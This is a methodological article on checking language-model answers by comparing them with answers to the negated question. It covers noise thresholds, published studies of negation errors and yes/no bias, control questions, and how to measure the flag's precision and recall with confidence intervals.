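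A cutoff at two standard deviations, or 0.06, would flag about 14 of the 300 pairs through noise alone, even if the model had no other inconsistency. At three standard deviations, or 0.09, it would flag about one. A remainder above the cutoff is probably not repeat noise, but that doesn't make the answer wrong. Noise sets only the minimum cutoff, and how far above it to go depends on how many flagged answers someone can review and how well the flag performs on questions with known answers.

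The normal approximation fails when a model usually repeats the same probability exactly but occasionally gives a very different one. Andrews and Sarkar found that 95% of the forecasts from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, were identical in all five passes. It is safer then to set the cutoff directly from the repeat differences, for example at a value that 99% of them stay below.

The lean can also vary with confidence, and a single average is then misleading. Jev's mean signed deviation is +0.13 for its least confident claims and +0.01 for its most confident ones. A confident pair with probabilities of 0.93 and 0.14 deviates by 0.07. Subtracting the overall average of 0.054 leaves 0.016, about one standard deviation of Jev's noise, but subtracting the average for confident pairs leaves 0.06, nearly four standard deviations. An uncertain pair with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.58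 deviates by 0.13, which is typical of its group even though the model affirms both statements. With a few hundred pairs, a user can calculate separate averages for about three levels of confidence. The averages have to come from the same model, readout, prompt and type of question as the pair being checked. For Qwen, changing the readout alone can reverse the sign of the average.

The noise measured by repeating a question doesn't include the effect of wording. A model may answer two versions of a question differently even when neither contains a negation. In a test by Fluri and colleagues, GPT-4's forecasts differed by more than 0.2 across paraphrases for 12.5% of questions, while its deviation on negated questions exceeded 0.2 for 10.9%. The paraphrase figure uses the largest gap among several wordings, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but rewording alone can clearly produce large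 gaps. It helps to ask a third question that states the claim in other words. If the answer changes by as much as the deviation on the negated question, that deviation isn't evidence of an inconsistency specific to the claim and its negation.

### How often models fail the check

How often a model contradicts itself limits how many of its errors the check can find. If the model gets 20% of its answers wrong and the check flags 5% of all its answers, the check can find at most a quarter of the errors, even if every flagged answer is wrong.

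In 2023, Fluri and colleagues found frequent failures when they tested models on 175 forecasting questions and their negations, using the median of several stated answers to reduce noise. GPT-3.5-turbo deviated by 0.34 on average and by more than 0.2 on 52.6% of the pairs. GPT-4 deviated by 0.10 on average and by more than 0.2 on 10.9% of the pairs. Telling GPT-4 to write out the opposite question first and answer both together cut that 10.9% to 2.9%, but its answers to paraphrased questions became slightly less consistent.

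Andrews and Sarkar (September 2026) made the broadest recent measurement, testing 15 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model saw a stock's last 60 daily returns and gave probabilities for the next day's return. Andrews and Sarkar divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked about all 14 combinations of ranges that are neither impossible nor certain, so the complement of each combination is also among the 14.

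They measured incoherence as the profit, per unit of total stake, that a bettor could guarantee by trading at the model's probabilities. For a single pair, this is half the absolute deviation, so probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.15. If the full set of 14 is made coherent with the smallest possible changes, the largest change to any one probability also equals the guaranteed profit. The probabilities of a claim and its negation in the set therefore have a sum that differs from 1 by at most twice the profit.

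The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, which means that the worst pair deviated on average by at most about 0.004 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.40 for Mistral Small 3.2. In 94 of the 100 cases that GPT-OSS-120B forecast, the profit was below 0.01, which keeps the deviations below 0.02. A cutoff of 0.1 would flag almost none of that model's forecasts, although they were far from perfect, with Brier scores for all 15 models between 0.197 and 0.216.

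The guaranteed profit depends heavily on the prompt. It fell when Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about an event and its complement in one request, and it dropped to about the level that rounding would produce when they put all 14 questions in one request. Irrelevant remarks could raise it roughly tenfold. The largest increases came from mentioning a gut feeling that the probability was around 70% or saying that one felt optimistic, but mentioning a morning coffee or a phone battery at 70% also raised the profit significantly.

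If a stray number in the prompt pulls each answer a tenth of the way towards 0.7, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.61 and 0.43, and their sum rises from 1 to 1.04. Any pull towards a number other than 0.5 changes the sum, because it moves both answers towards the same value, when a rise in one should come with an equal fall in the other. Running the check on real user questions will therefore show more deviations than running it on cleaned-up versions, and some of the extra ones come from irrelevant text in the prompt.

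Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, also found a large gap in consistency between separate chats and a single chat. They tested three models on ten forecasts and their negations, along with 20 sets of questions for two other consistency rules. In separate chats, almost every model broke each rule in more than half of its tests. Within one chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one test in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. These rates count any deviation, however small, as a violation, so they overstate how often a practical check would flag an answer.

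Some of their examples still show large deviations. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% chance that it would not, a deviation of 0.23. A yes/no check would have passed this pair, so comparing the probabilities makes more sense for forecasts. Yuan and colleagues describe incoherence as the normal result of asking a language model about related events one at a time.

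*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) seems to contradict all this. The researchers gave GPT-5 questions about the 2020 US presidential election that 553 people had already answered. GPT-5 answered as each person in turn, taking on their age, sex, education and home state. When people gave the chances of Trump and Biden in a given state, the sum differed from 1 by 0.248 on average. For GPT-5, the average difference was 0.00004, or about seven percentage points in total over 1,659 pairs. Since GPT-5 answered in whole percentages, at most about seven pairs can have deviated.

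That is a far easier test than the one described here. The second question was whether Biden would win the state, not whether Trump would fail to win it, so GPT-5 never had to handle a negation. The model also always had its last seven questions and answers in view, and each session began with the six questions about single states, so its answer about one candidate was available when it gave the other. Near-perfect sums under these conditions fit the results of Andrews and Sarkar and of Filbry and colleagues for questions asked together, but are weak evidence about separate sessions.

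In 18.8% of its judgments about two events both happening, GPT-5 also broke the rule that the combination can't be more probable than either event alone. Even if the probabilities a model gives to a claim and its negation always sum to 1, a check based on a different rule may find inconsistencies.

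## How to tell a wrong answer from poor handling of negation

A model can answer a question correctly and still get the negated question wrong. Suppose it says yes to "Is it true that Canberra is the capital of Australia?" and then, as if the "not" were missing, says yes to "Is it true that Canberra is not the capital of Australia?" The two answers contradict each other, so the check flags the first answer as an error even though it is right. A model that mishandles negation more often will have more of its right answers flagged.

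### What errors on the negation cost

In this section, a is the share of claims that the model answers wrongly, and b is the share of negations it answers wrongly. A pair fails when exactly one of its answers is wrong. If the errors are independent, a(1 − b) of all pairs fail because of the claim and (1 − a)b fail because of the negation. The flag's precision, the share of flagged answers that are wrong, is therefore

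precision = a(1 − b) / [a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b].

The table applies this to a model that gets 15% of claims wrong. Its last three columns drop the assumption of independence.

| b | Failed pairs | Precision | Recall | Failed pairs, overlapping errors | Precision, overlapping errors | Recall, overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 18.5% | 0.77 | 0.95 | 12% | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 0.15 | 25.5% | 0.50 | 0.85 | 6% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
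| 0.30 | 36% | 0.29 | 0.70 | 21% | 0.14 | 0.20 |

If the errors are independent, a flagged answer is more likely to be wrong than the average answer as long as b is below 0.5. At b = 0.5, the precision equals a, so the flag carries no information.

Real errors do overlap, because a settled error usually makes both answers wrong. Write w for the share of pairs in which both answers are wrong and F for the share of pairs that fail. Then F = a + b − 2w, and

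precision = (a − w) / F = 1/2 + (a − b) / (2F).

This holds however the errors are related. The last three columns of the table set w to 80% of the smaller error rate. Overlap makes fewer pairs fail, which pushes precision further from one half. Precision rises if the model does worse on claims than on negations, and falls if it does worse on negations. Recall drops in every row.

Overlooking "not" makes the two answers depend on each other in a different way, because the model answers the negation as if it were the original claim. Suppose this is the only reason a model's answers ever contradict each other, and it happens on a random sample of questions. If 15% of the model's original answers are wrong, then 15% of the flagged answers are wrong, the same share as among the answers that pass. The flag then shows where the model missed "not", but it doesn't help identify which original answers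 are wrong.

### What tests of negation have found

In 2020, Kassner and Schütze argued that language models learn too little about negation from ordinary training text. *Language models are not naysayers* (Truong, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) tested whether larger models still had this problem. Models completed sentences such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of ...", and the study counted wrong completions like "painkiller". Within the GPT-Neo family, larger models made this mistake more often. Putting the positive sentence before the negated one made the mistake much more common, because the models tended to repeat the word they had just been given, as Kassner and Schütze had also found. On tests of reasoning with negation, only models with extra training in following instructions did better than chance.

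The 2025 study by Seo and colleagues resembles the check more closely. A model reads an answer and background information, then decides whether the answer is a hallucination, meaning it conflicts with the background or with known facts. Seo and colleagues added "not" to the answer, which reversed the correct verdict. Their dataset, NegHalu, covers question answering, dialogue, summaries, hypotheses about scientific papers and short biographies. They tested four small open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters.

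On the first three tasks, half the items were hallucinations, so guessing would score 50%. Llama 3 8B averaged 74% accuracy on the original answers and 51% on the negated ones. Mistral 7B fell from 63% to 51%, and Qwen3 4B from 58% to 42%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't help much, since accuracy on the negated answers stayed between 46% and 54% for all four models.

The best evidence that language models mishandle "not", rather than lack the relevant fact, comes from *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The study tested six open-weight models on 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ..." and the same sentence without "not". For each prompt, it compared the model's scores for one right and one wrong next word. The models scored the right word higher in 92% to 97% of the positive prompts but only 45% to 58% of the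 negated ones. In at least 95% of pairs, adding "not" shifted the scores towards the word that the negation makes correct, but the shift was often too small to put that word ahead.

Zhou and colleagues traced part of the problem to the models' later layers, which promote words that often occur near the negated concept. When they stopped those layers from passing information between words, accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, and it also rose for the other five models. They reported the best result over all possible starting layers, which somewhat overstates the method's benefit, but the improvement shows that these models had information about the right answer that they did not use.

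If a model's probability changes too little when a question is negated, its answers can look contradictory. A model that assigns a probability of 0.95 to a claim and 0.55 to its negation answers yes to both, even though the claim's probability is much higher.

Models still have this weakness in 2026. Yoon and colleagues asked questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" and counted how often a model repeated its answer to the original question. They used only questions the model had originally answered correctly, so every repetition reflected poor handling of negation, not a gap in knowledge. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer 52% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 40% of the time. The rates for six open models ranged from 37% to 71%.

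These percentages can't serve as b in the precision formula, because the questions are open-ended and odd. Someone who read "What is not the capital of Spain?" might well think the "not" was a typo. The study is still relevant to the check because the six open models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues' explanation is that the models handle "not" mostly by suppressing the original answer and promoting some favourite alternative, and that the suppression can be too weak to overcome a strongly supported answer. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, however, the models mainly built a new representation of the negated concept, and suppression played a smaller part.

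If yes/no questions show the same link with confidence, the flag could do worse than chance. Suppose a model is confident about 600 of 1,000 claims and gets 30 of those wrong. It is unsure about the other 400 and gets 120 wrong. It overlooks "not" on 20% of the confident pairs and 10% of the unsure ones, and its answers are otherwise consistent. The check then flags 120 confident answers, 6 of them wrong, and 40 unsure answers, 12 of them wrong. Only 11% of the flagged answers are wrong, compared with 15% of all answers.

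*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, a July 2026 study of 29 models, provides the broadest recent evidence on yes/no questions. In one item, the premise is that Savir must be at the party, and the question is "Is it true that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" The negated version begins "Is it false that" instead. The models answered directly, with reasoning turned off or reduced where the settings allowed. When the conclusion followed from the premises, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 99.4% of the affirmative questions right but only 63.6% of the negated ones. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 89.2% to 76.2%. GPT-5.4-mini did slightly better on the negated questions, getting 71.0% right compared with 67.1% of the affirmative ones.

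I leave out the items whose conclusion doesn't follow, because their answer key is doubtful. For example, "Savir might be at the party" implies neither that he will probably be there nor that this is false. Yet the study counts "yes" as the right answer to "Is it false that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" A cautious model could reasonably answer "no" to both this question and the version without the negation.

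The next table puts the error rates from both studies into the precision formula.

| Test | Model | Claims wrong (a) | Negations wrong (b) | Precision if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination verdicts | Llama 3 8B | 26% | 49% | 27% |
| Hallucination verdicts | Mistral 7B | 37% | 49% | 38% |
| Hallucination verdicts | Qwen3 4B | 42% | 58% | 34% |
| Probability inferences | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.6% | 36% | 1% |
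| Probability inferences | Claude Opus 4.7 | 11% | 24% | 28% |
| Probability inferences | GPT-5.4-mini | 33% | 29% | 55% |

For the small models, a flagged answer would be about as likely to be wrong as any other, or less likely. In the most extreme case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gets so few claims wrong that at most 2% of its failed pairs could contain a wrong original answer, regardless of how its errors are related. For Claude Opus 4.7, a flagged answer would be wrong more than twice as often as the average answer, though most flags would still be false alarms.

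These figures are calculated from overall error rates because neither study reports how often both answers in a pair were wrong. The second study also includes questions of the form "Does it not follow that ...?", on which the Claude models lost 60 points or more. That wording encourages agreement, so b would probably be lower with better-worded questions. Newer models, and models that reason before answering, may also do better.

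### Leaning towards yes or no

A model can also fail the check without misreading anything, if it leans towards yes or towards no whatever the question is.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models share the human habit of agreeing with whatever a survey asks. He gave five models questions about legal texts in several forms. A neutral question offered two options, such as "valid" and "void". Other forms asked whether a clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, and whether the model disagreed. On the English texts, changing the neutral question to a yes/no question raised the number of answers rejecting the first option by 31% to 203%. The German and Polish texts showed no clear pattern. Braun concludes that in English the models lean towards answering "no", whether that expresses agreement or disagreement.

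The counts support only part of this conclusion. For the "disagree" questions, Braun compares the number of "no" answers with how often the model had chosen the second option on the neutral question. But a model that says no to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" is choosing the first option. Here are his counts for the 3,394 English questions as percentages:

| Model | First option on the neutral question | Yes to "Is it ...?" | Yes to "Do you agree?" | Yes to "Do you disagree?" | Sum of the last two |
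|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 59% | 67% | 59% | 126% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 38% | 42% | 78% | 120% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 71% | 75% | 53% | 128% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 37% | 38% | 92% | 130% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 37% | 42% | 57% | 98% |

A consistent model can't answer yes to both of the last two questions, so the two percentages should add up to at most 100%. For four of the five models, the total is at least 120%. Those models must have answered that they both agreed and disagreed on at least a fifth of the questions, which looks like a lean towards "yes". The lean towards "no" appears only when Braun compares the yes/no question with the neutral one. So the direction of the lean depends on which questions are compared, even for the same models and texts.

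The lean toward yes or no also depends on the model. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* measures it as a model's accuracy when the right answer is yes minus its accuracy when the right answer is no. The values run from +0.84 for Qwen3 0.6B to −0.66 for Gemma 4 E2B. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores +0.10, Claude Opus 4.7 −0.25 and GPT-5.4-mini −0.34.

The doubtful negated items probably exaggerate the leans towards no. On affirmative questions alone, the lean is +0.35 for Sonnet, +0.02 for Opus and −0.22 for GPT-5.4-mini. The direction still differs between models, and negation can't explain this because these questions contain none. The content of the question also matters. On the easiest type of inference, from "probably" to "might", 28 of the 29 models leaned towards yes.

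Negation can also give a model a bias it doesn't otherwise have. In the study by Seo and colleagues, Mistral 7B did about equally well on true and hallucinated answers before negation. Afterwards it recognised 578 of 600 hallucinated answers but only 39 of 600 true ones, because it called almost every negated sentence a hallucination. A user who measured this model's bias only on claims without negation would have missed the problem.

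### Does affirming both show a real conflict?

Some researchers take contradictory answers as a sign that the model's knowledge is contradictory too. Allen and colleagues ask a model to verify an answer in one prompt and to refute it in another. They write that a yes to both reflects "genuine LLM inconsistency that no verbalization strategy can resolve", where "verbalization" means how a user words the claim.

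The paper's strongest evidence is that withholding verdicts when the model gave the same response to both prompts raised the accuracy score of the remaining verdicts by about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. If contradictions came only from clumsy wording, they would fall on right and wrong answers alike, and removing them wouldn't help. However, the gain also includes cases in which the model could neither verify nor refute the answer. Contradictions also varied by topic. With the same pair of prompts, models affirmed both for 64% of questions about video games and 36% of those about history, though the topic samples were small. The paper also describes 92 conflicts in a set of statements about medicines, but those are between the model's verdicts and rules that the researchers deliberately got wrong, so they don't show the model contradicting itself.

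Their own results are the main evidence against their reading. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4o affirmed both the original and its negation in 5.8% of cases when the prompt asked for a direct verdict. The rate rose to 56.0% with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning, and was 51.0% when that prompt also gave examples. For all six models, the rate at least quadrupled from the direct prompt to the step-by-step one. The questions and the models' stored knowledge were the same throughout.

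The additional contradictions may still be meaningful. Reasoning may bring up conflicting evidence that a model misses when it gives a quick verdict. But having to reason about refuting an answer may also lead a model to reject it without good grounds. The accuracy scores are mixed. With examples and reasoning, GPT-4o's remaining verdicts scored 0.83, compared with 0.67 for direct verdicts, so many of the extra contradictions probably fell on hard questions. GPT-4o Mini's score went from 0.60 to 0.59, although it also withheld many more verdicts.

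Li and colleagues argue that the incoherence they measured comes partly from how they read out the probabilities, since two readouts of one model deviated in opposite directions. Wording also matters. Jev's probability for the complement differed by 0.060 on average between a wording with "not" and a list, almost as much as its average complement deviation of 0.064. They also cite an independent audit of Jev in which negation caused no larger inconsistencies than rewording did. For Qwen3.8-27B's next-token probabilities, however, the two wordings differed by 0.106, while the average deviation was 0.293, so wording alone is unlikely to explain most of that model's incoherence.

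Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, argue that language models can't avoid such contradictions. A model spreads a total probability of 1 over everything it could write. Some of that goes to other text, so a sentence and its negation together get less than 1. This argument applies to the probability that the model writes each sentence, not to the probability of yes after dividing by P(yes) + P(no), so it doesn't show that the check must fail.

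They argue more broadly that a model treats "not" like any other word, when logically it should reverse the probability of the sentence. They propose calculating the probability of a negated sentence as 1 minus that of the positive sentence. On two sets of inference questions with negation, this raised accuracy by 13% and 91%, which suggests that the errors often came from the negated wording rather than from missing knowledge. The method can't be used to find errors, though, because the two probabilities always add up to 1, so every pair would pass the check.

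When a model answers yes to both a question and its negation, its answers contradict each other under that particular prompt and readout. Given the jump from 6% to 56%, we can't treat the contradiction as direct evidence of a conflict in the model's knowledge. It can still indicate that the model is unreliable on that question, and additional questions can help check whether it is.

### Controls

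Take the claim that an existing museum opened before 1950. A user can add three questions to the usual pair, each in its own session:

| Purpose | Question |
|---|---|
| Claim | Is it true that the museum opened before 1950? |
| Negation | Is it true that the museum did not open before 1950? |
| Paraphrase of the claim | Is it true that the museum's opening year was 1949 or earlier? |
| Second wording of the complement | Is it true that the museum opened in 1950 or later? |
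| Choice | Did the museum open before 1950, or in 1950 or later? |

A paraphrase without negation helps check yes/no answers much as it helps check probabilities. If the model answers yes to the claim and no to the paraphrase, its answer is unstable even without the word "not", so poor handling of negation isn't needed to explain the contradiction. If it answers yes to both, general sensitivity to wording is a less likely explanation. Two yes answers don't rule out a consistent error, because a model that has firmly learned something false will probably repeat it in other words.

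The complement can also be worded without "not". If the model rejects "opened in 1950 or later" but affirms "did not open before 1950", it has probably misread the negation. If it affirms both, misreading "not" can't fully explain the contradiction.

Replacing one negative form with another is a weaker control, because the new form can introduce its own problem. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 78.5% of questions right when they began "Is it incorrect that ...?" or "Is it invalid to conclude that ...?" When the questions used "not correct" and "not valid" instead, it got 17.5% right, and its share of yes answers rose from 24% to 85%. The average gap across all 29 models was 19 points. The versions with "not" can be read as leading questions, so the gap is probably weak evidence about the models' logical ability.

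**Negations with known answers** measure b directly. They should resemble the real questions in topic and wording, and half of them should be true. With 400 of them and an error rate of 10%, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points. The user should also report the error rates for true and false negations separately, because an overall rate can hide a large difference between them. Mistral 7B's accuracy was 96% on false negated answers and 7% on true ones, but its overall accuracy of 51% looks like guessing. It also helps to include some facts that the model gets right in every positive wording, because an error on their negations can't come from not knowing the fact.

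**Correcting for answer bias** removes failures caused by a constant bias toward yes or no. The correction is easiest in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which are zero at p = 0.5. Suppose the model's evidence for the claim is x and the bias adds c to the log odds of yes on both questions. The log odds are then x + c for the claim and −x + c for the negation. Their average is the bias, c, and half their difference is the evidence, x.

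For example, suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.40 to a claim and 0.20 to its negation, so it rejects both. The log odds are −0.41 and −1.39, and their average is −0.90. If the average over the other pairs is −0.70, most of the −0.90 comes from the model's usual tendency to reject statements. Subtracting −0.70 from each log odds value gives corrected probabilities of 0.57 and 0.33. The pair now passes, and the model slightly favors the claim.

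The correction for a model's lean toward one answer has to be estimated from other question pairs. Subtracting a pair's own average forces its two probabilities to sum to 1, so the check can no longer find a contradiction. Older calibration methods estimate the lean from a content-free input or from the average answer over a batch of questions. A content-free input would miss a lean that appears only when the question contains "not".

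**The choice question** avoids yes and no. The user should ask it with the options in both orders, in case the model prefers whichever comes first. Some disagreement with the yes/no answers is normal. Li and colleagues found that the probabilities from the two formats differed by 0.09 on average for Jev and 0.13 for Qwen3.8-27B's next-token readout.

The combinations below all start from a failed pair in which the model affirmed both the claim and its negation.

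| Paraphrase | "In 1950 or later" | Likeliest explanation | What to do with the original yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | The model misread "not". | Keep it, unless there are other reasons for doubt. |
| no | yes | The original answer is the odd one out. | Treat it as suspect. |
| no | no | The answer changes with the wording. | Treat it as uncertain. |
| yes | yes | The model leans towards yes, or its answers really conflict. | Correct for the lean and ask the choice question. |

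These explanations are inferences from what each control changes, and nobody has measured how often they are right. Even in the first row, the original answer may be an error that the model repeats when it answers the paraphrase.

Asking the additional questions only about failed pairs saves money, but a random sample of passing pairs should get them too, as a baseline. If the paraphrase changes the answer in 20% of failed pairs and also in 20% of passing pairs, that rate is not a sign of trouble specific to the failed pairs.

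## How to test the flag on questions with known answers

A failed check marks a wrong original answer more often for some models, readouts and types of question than for others. To measure how often, a user can run the check on yes/no questions with known answers, flag the pairs that fail, and only then look up which original answers were wrong.

### The procedure

1. Collect questions like those the model will face in use, with about as many true claims as false ones. One label per question is enough, because it also settles the right answer to the negation.
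2. Fix the wording, the readout, any threshold and the treatment of refusals before seeing any results.
3. Ask the claim and the negation in separate sessions. Ask the original question again in a third session, for a comparison described below.
4. Compute the flags without the labels and save them.
5. Add the labels and sort the questions into four groups: both answers right, only the original wrong, only the negated one wrong, and both wrong.

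Separate accuracy figures for the two forms can't replace the last step, because they don't show how often both answers in a pair were wrong.

The model calls can be cheap compared with the labels. Li and colleagues paid less than eight US cents for all 3,360 calls to Jev.

### An invented example

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions in both forms. Both answers are right on 784 questions, only the original is wrong on 54, only the negated answer is wrong on 66, and both are wrong on 96. These numbers are invented. The pairs with exactly one wrong answer fail the check, which gives this table:

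| | Original answer wrong | Original answer right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 54 | 66 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 96 | 784 | 880 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The usual figures all follow from it.

| Figure | Calculation | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 54 / 120 = 45% | Somebody who reviews the flagged answers finds an error in slightly less than half of them. |
| Recall | 54 / 150 = 36% | The flag catches about one wrong answer in three. |
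| False-alarm rate | 66 / 850 = 7.8% | The flag falls on about one right answer in thirteen. |
| Coverage | 880 / 1,000 = 88% | The system still answers 88% of questions if it withholds the flagged answers. |
| Accuracy on the answers kept | 784 / 880 = 89.1% | Without the flag, accuracy is 85%. |

The flag is useful even at 45% precision, because a flagged answer is three times as likely to be wrong as the average answer and four times as likely as one that passes. An answer that passes still has an 11% chance of being wrong, so passing is only weak evidence that the answer is correct.

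The AUROC is 0.64, calculated by comparing random pairs of one wrong and one right answer. Only the wrong answer is flagged in 33% of pairs, and only the right one in 5%. The other 62% are ties, which count as half. Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, proves that the AUROC of a yes/no flag equals the average of the recall and one minus the false-alarm rate, here (0.36 + 0.922) / 2. Some software gives ties no credit and would report 0.33 for the same data, which looks worse than guessing.

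Muschelli also warns against using this number to compare a yes/no flag with a graded score such as the complement deviation. A graded score lets the user choose how many answers to withhold, while a yes/no flag fixes that number. The comparison is fairer when both withhold the same number of answers.

Precision also depends on how often the model is wrong. If the recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same but only 5% of the original answers are wrong, the flag catches 18 errors per 1,000 questions and raises 74 false alarms. Its precision falls to 20%, although the AUROC is still 0.64. Precision measured on a hard benchmark therefore doesn't carry over to easy everyday questions.

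Mistakes in the answer key make the flag look worse than it is. When the model answers both forms correctly but the label is wrong, the pair counts as two consistent errors that the flag missed. If 2% of the labels in the example were wrong, the measured recall would drop from 36% to about 33%, with almost no change in precision. Anyone who rechecks labels should recheck them in all four groups, because correcting only the apparent misses would bias the results in the flag's favour.

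### How many flagged answers are enough

The precision of 45% rests on 120 flagged answers, and another 1,000 questions would give a somewhat different figure. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a handbook page from the US standards institute, recommends the Wilson interval for proportions like this one. With precision p, n flagged answers and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

[p + z²/(2n) ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

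The error rate among flagged answers, 54 of 120, has an interval of 36% to 54%. Among answers that pass, the error rate is 96 of 880, with an interval of 9% to 13%. These intervals are far apart, so the flag helps predict which of this model's original answers are wrong. Recall, 54 of the 150 wrong answers, has an interval of 29% to 44%.

The familiar formula, p ± z √(p(1 − p)/n), gives nearly the same result for 120 flags but fails for small numbers. If none of five flagged answers is wrong, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the precision were certainly zero, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 43%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests of models whose true accuracies were known. With 100 questions, the familiar formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval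 did well even on smaller tests.

To estimate the flag's precision p within a margin of error m, a user needs n = z²p(1 − p)/m² flagged answers, where z is set by the confidence level. The number of questions needed to produce that many flags depends on how often the model contradicts itself on a question and its negation. The table assumes a precision near 45%.

| Margin of error | Flagged answers needed | Questions if 12% of pairs fail | Questions if 2% of pairs fail |
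|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 percentage points | 95 | about 790 | about 4,750 |
| ±5 percentage points | 380 | about 3,170 | about 19,000 |

A reasonable target is about 100 flagged answers. Thirty can be enough if you only need to show that the flag beats chance. If 13 of 30 flagged answers are wrong, the 95% confidence interval for their error rate is 27% to 61%, well above an overall error rate of 15%. A pilot with 100 questions would produce about 12 flags. If five of those were wrong, the interval would be 19% to 68%, which is too wide for most decisions.

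Testing a consistent model takes many more questions, but not all of them need labels. The user can ask thousands of unlabelled questions and have people check the flagged answers and a random sample of the passing answers. The checkers shouldn't know which answers were flagged. In the example, checking 200 of the 880 passing answers might turn up 22 errors, which would put the recall at about 36%. Sampling error in the passing answers alone gives a range of roughly 28% to 45%.

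These intervals assume that the questions are independent. Errors on questions about the same document often occur together, so five such questions carry less information than five unrelated ones. Li and colleagues had three question pairs for each item, and they kept each item's pairs together when they resampled their data to compute intervals.

The intervals also treat the questions as a sample from a larger set of similar ones. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on similar questions in general. A narrower interval is suitable only for someone who cares about the fixed set alone, not for a user who wants to rely on the flag for future questions.

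### Fair comparisons

Higher accuracy after withholding 120 answers proves little until the user compares it with the accuracy after withholding 120 answers chosen another way. The simplest alternative is to choose at random. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of systems that identify molecules, uses this baseline and reports that it leaves the error rate unchanged at every level of coverage. In the example, 120 random answers would include about 18 wrong ones, usually between 11 and 25, and accuracy on the rest would stay near 85%.

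A harder test compares the negation flag with a simpler one. The second call repeats the original question, with the model's normal randomness switched on, and the answer is flagged if it changes. Without this comparison, a user might credit the negation with a benefit that comes from asking twice.

Precision alone is a poor way to compare the two flags. When two answers to an identical question differ, one is right and one is wrong, and if the user generated both with the same settings, each is equally likely to be wrong. The repeat flag therefore has a precision of about 50% for any model, but the number of errors it finds varies.

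Suppose the model changes its answer to 60 of the 1,000 questions when the question is repeated, and 30 of those 60 original answers were wrong. To withhold 120 answers in total, the user adds 60 picked at random from the rest, and about 8 of these added answers are also wrong.

| Answers withheld | Wrong answers among the 120 | Accuracy on the 880 kept |
|---|---|---|
| 120 at random | about 18 | 85.0% |
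| 60 that changed on repeating, plus 60 at random | about 38 | 87.2% |
| 120 flagged by the negated question | 54 | 89.1% |
| 120 wrong answers (a perfect flag) | 120 | 96.6% |

Here, asking the negated question is a better use of the second call than repeating the original question, even though its precision is lower. If more than about 105 answers had changed on the repeat, repeating would have done at least as well.

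When the readout gives a probability, the user can run a third comparison without a second call by withholding the 120 answers with probabilities closest to 0.5. This could work as well as the negation check on a model like Jev, whose contradictions were mostly on claims where its confidence was already low.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, show why the budget matters. They asked models for their confidence in an answer and, separately, in rival answers, then lowered the first confidence if the total was too high. Their full method combined this with repeated sampling and used about ten calls, as did a baseline that only sampled repeatedly. On trivia questions with Qwen3-8B, the full method reached an AUROC of 0.879, compared with 0.785 for the baseline, which still scored lower with 100 samples. The full method used 32%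 more compute than the baseline when both made about ten calls.

The result also depended on the model and readout. For GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, the version without token probabilities scored 0.605, while repetition scored 0.750. Rival answers aren't negations, so neither result measures how well the negation check would do. Still, a user can't assume that the logical check will beat repetition.

Both flags should run on the same questions, because some sets are easier than others. To get an interval for the difference between the flags' results, the user draws 1,000 questions from the 1,000 with replacement, computes both results on that draw, and repeats this a few thousand times. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) compares error detectors this way. Bowyer and colleagues found that such resampling gives intervals that are too narrow for tests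 of up to 100 questions.

### Signs of a misleading result

The first thing to look for in someone else's report is the two-by-two table of flags and errors, or enough figures to rebuild it. STARD, a reporting standard for medical studies that evaluate diagnostic tests, calls for such a table. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis*, a review of AI systems that listen to children's lungs, found that many studies didn't provide enough figures to reconstruct one. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) has since set out minimum reporting requirements for studies of AI-based tests.

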